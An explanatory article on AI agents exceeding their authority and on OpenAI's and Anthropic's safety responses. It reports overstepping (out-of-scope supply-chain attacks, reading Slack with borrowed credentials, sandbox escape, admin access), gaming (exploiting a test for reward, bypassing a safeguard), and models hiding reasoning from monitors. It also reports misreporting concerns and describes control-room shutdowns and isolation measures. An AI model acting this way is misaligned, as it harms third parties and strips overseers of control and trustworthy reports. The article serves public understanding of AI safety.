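The break-in shows that agents can attack a real company without anyone directing them to. It doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the agents were working on hacking tasks, some perhaps impossible, with reduced safeguards and far more computing power for reasoning than usual. Few customers would create all of those conditions. But OpenAI found milder forms of the same behaviour elsewhere in its training. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, exploited a flaw in the test to copy the original and received a high reward for it. Training can therefore encourage a model to break rules even when its task has nothing to do with hacking.

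### Astra in a simulated internet

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour before OpenAI released it. The institute ran the tests with the model's cyber classifiers off, in a simulation where no attack could reach a real target. A supply-chain attack puts harmful code into software that other people rely on. Astra completed one outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

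The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A request for permission is therefore a weak safeguard unless a person answers it and the agent has to wait for the answer.

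OpenAI's own tests had put the models in the opposite order, since only Sol had attacked the systems around its hacking tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. The flagged actions included using a service's login details to read Slack messages and changing a program to get round a safeguard.

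These results are compatible, because a model can behave better in most work and worse in one kind of situation. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Even a low rate can produce many incidents. Astra's 34 flags amount to about one for every 1,600 tasks, so a company that ran a million similar tasks daily would get about 630 serious flags a day.

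The 29.2% figure doesn't predict how often Astra will attack someone when a customer uses it. The public version has its classifiers on, and the institute noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The model may also have recognised that it was in a simulation, which could have made it behave better, because it expected someone to check its work, or worse, because no real person could be harmed. The institute called this the main limitation of its results, but still thought it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

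The AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two. In July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet.

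In all of these security tests, the agent's task was to break into something, so a mistake about the target could turn the exercise into a real attack. An agent that overstepped its instructions while planning a holiday might only book the wrong hotel. The tests are most relevant to Astra's use in professional security work, where customers give agents similar tasks and may face looser filters.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

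In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. There were also concerns about whether it reported its actions accurately. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford explains in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that asking a system to achieve a goal does not permit it to do everything that might help. For example, a customer who asks an agent to tidy a folder has not authorised it to delete someone else's files.

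This fault affects honest customers, so stricter vetting would not remove it. If the agent also reports its actions inaccurately, the customer may not learn what went wrong in time to correct it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell.

OpenAI considered the fault serious enough to give up a release, but its decision doesn't show how often an ordinary customer would have met the fault or how much damage would have followed. Baronchelli, who supported the decision, said the published information did not reveal how likely this model was to cause harm. That likelihood matters because a brake that fails once in ten stops calls for a very different response from one that fails once in a million.

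Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not correct the cause. The developer would need to show that the improvement carried over to new situations. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that this model had stricter safeguards against risky cybersecurity requests and that wider access required an additional security review. Those measures address misuse, but to show that it had overcome the problem with GPT-6.1, OpenAI would also need evidence that the new model kept to its instructions.

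### "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe"

The dispute over future models became public on 24 November, when Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said these models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders, however, thought researchers could solve the problem.

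According to the sources, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model may learn to get the reward by cheating, including by evading its safeguards. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than their developers would be able to trick them.

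More than two dozen sources is a large number for a news report, but they were anonymous, and their number doesn't show what share of employees agreed. Outsiders also can't test the unreleased models. But the claims about reward and hidden reasoning have some independent support. OpenAI found increasing cheating in the training that contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, and had reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

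Anthropic's spokesperson denied that keeping the strongest models inside the company would make them safe, and said the company's responsibility began in training and included its own use of models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither spokesperson disputed that the strongest unreleased models were hard to control.

Withholding a model protects the public from customers who would misuse it. But employees may still give the model access to the company's code, messages and research computers, which a customer could not. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A model with such access might weaken the safeguards on other models or help someone steal their weights. The developer would have to secure its own use of the model as carefully as a public release, and fewer outsiders would be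 able to notice a failure.

### Safeguards before release

OpenAI described its approach to these dangers on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next. It uses several layers of protection at each stage so that one layer can fail without causing a disaster, but relies on different layers as the model gains more access.

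| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolated environments | Sandboxing and monitoring, with no live internet access during frontier training |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and outside organisations | Alignment and system-level controls, including those against misuse |

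OpenAI relies heavily on isolating new models during research because it can't yet be confident that they will behave as intended. It has teams of its strongest models look for ways out so that engineers can close them. These tests become harder to interpret as models improve, because a barrier that stopped one model may not stop a more capable one.

An incident on 20 September shows how hard it is to isolate a model. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) reports that a research model in training exploited a network configuration error and gained limited internet access, two months after the Hugging Face break-in and despite the new barriers. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Its monitoring had improved, since it caught this failure sooner than the one in July.

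OpenAI now has a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but people or other systems must first notice the problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Activity that raises a serious concern could therefore continue for about an hour.

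That is quick enough to interrupt many long attacks. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model, running without the public version's guardrails, took 5 hours and 18 minutes in its fastest attack on the AI Security Institute's simulated company network. But a model could delete a database or publish private records in far less than an hour. The developer needs to block actions like these in advance or require a person to approve them.

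OpenAI also wants to prepare safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling them an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in older industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

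### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next model for at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Mathur reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

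Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Security and alignment work would be exempt once the company had cleared the model for internal use. The wait would give researchers time to find problems before a flawed model helps to build its successor. Fourteen days is short, given that OpenAI's agents misbehaved for weeks before anyone understood the problem. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

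Critics questioned how much Anthropic had given up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't verify the original date or the start of training, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is adequate. Anthropic had also told prospective investors in October that it had delayed a new model by more than a month. According to the article, the delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, though it held some newer models back from general release until their misuse classifiers improved.

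A six-week delay can matter in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But the length of a delay measures how much the company gives up, and is weak evidence of whether the work will succeed. An outside evaluator could judge that better by trying to steal the weights or by testing whether a new alignment method works in unfamiliar situations.

### An earlier condition or an admission?

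These measures mostly apply release by mitigation at an earlier stage. A company names the protections it requires, waits until it judges them adequate, and then trains the model or lets its staff use it. OpenAI's 2025 framework already required sufficient safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". The 2026 measures add more reviews and apply the same approach to the decision to begin training.

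The condition is harder to apply before training than at release. At release, a developer can measure the model's capabilities and attack its safeguards, but before training it has to predict both the capabilities and how well the planned safeguards will contain them. Smaller training runs help, and OpenAI used them in August while it held back its largest run. But Yudkowsky and Soares object, about superintelligence, that a small run may not reveal a danger that appears only in a more capable model.

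The companies have also made real concessions in their actions and statements. OpenAI already had classifiers, monitoring and isolated environments when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it evidently did not think these safeguards could make up for a model that exceeded its authority. It has also admitted that it can't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company's view that developers should not pursue AI self-improvement with no human involvement "unless and until it can be done safely".

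Each of these statements means "not yet", not that a model can never be made safe. In WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei doesn't explain why this will remain true or how the company would find out if it were wrong.

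The disagreement depends partly on whether better control will come from guarding a model or from changing how it behaves. Barriers and monitors can compensate for some bad behaviour as long as the model can't defeat them. If models get better at escaping isolation and hiding their reasoning, each added barrier will reduce the risk by less, and developers will depend more on alignment. They would then need evidence that a model behaves well even when it could escape or deceive them unnoticed. Tests in which testers can see everything the model does provide only part of that evidence.
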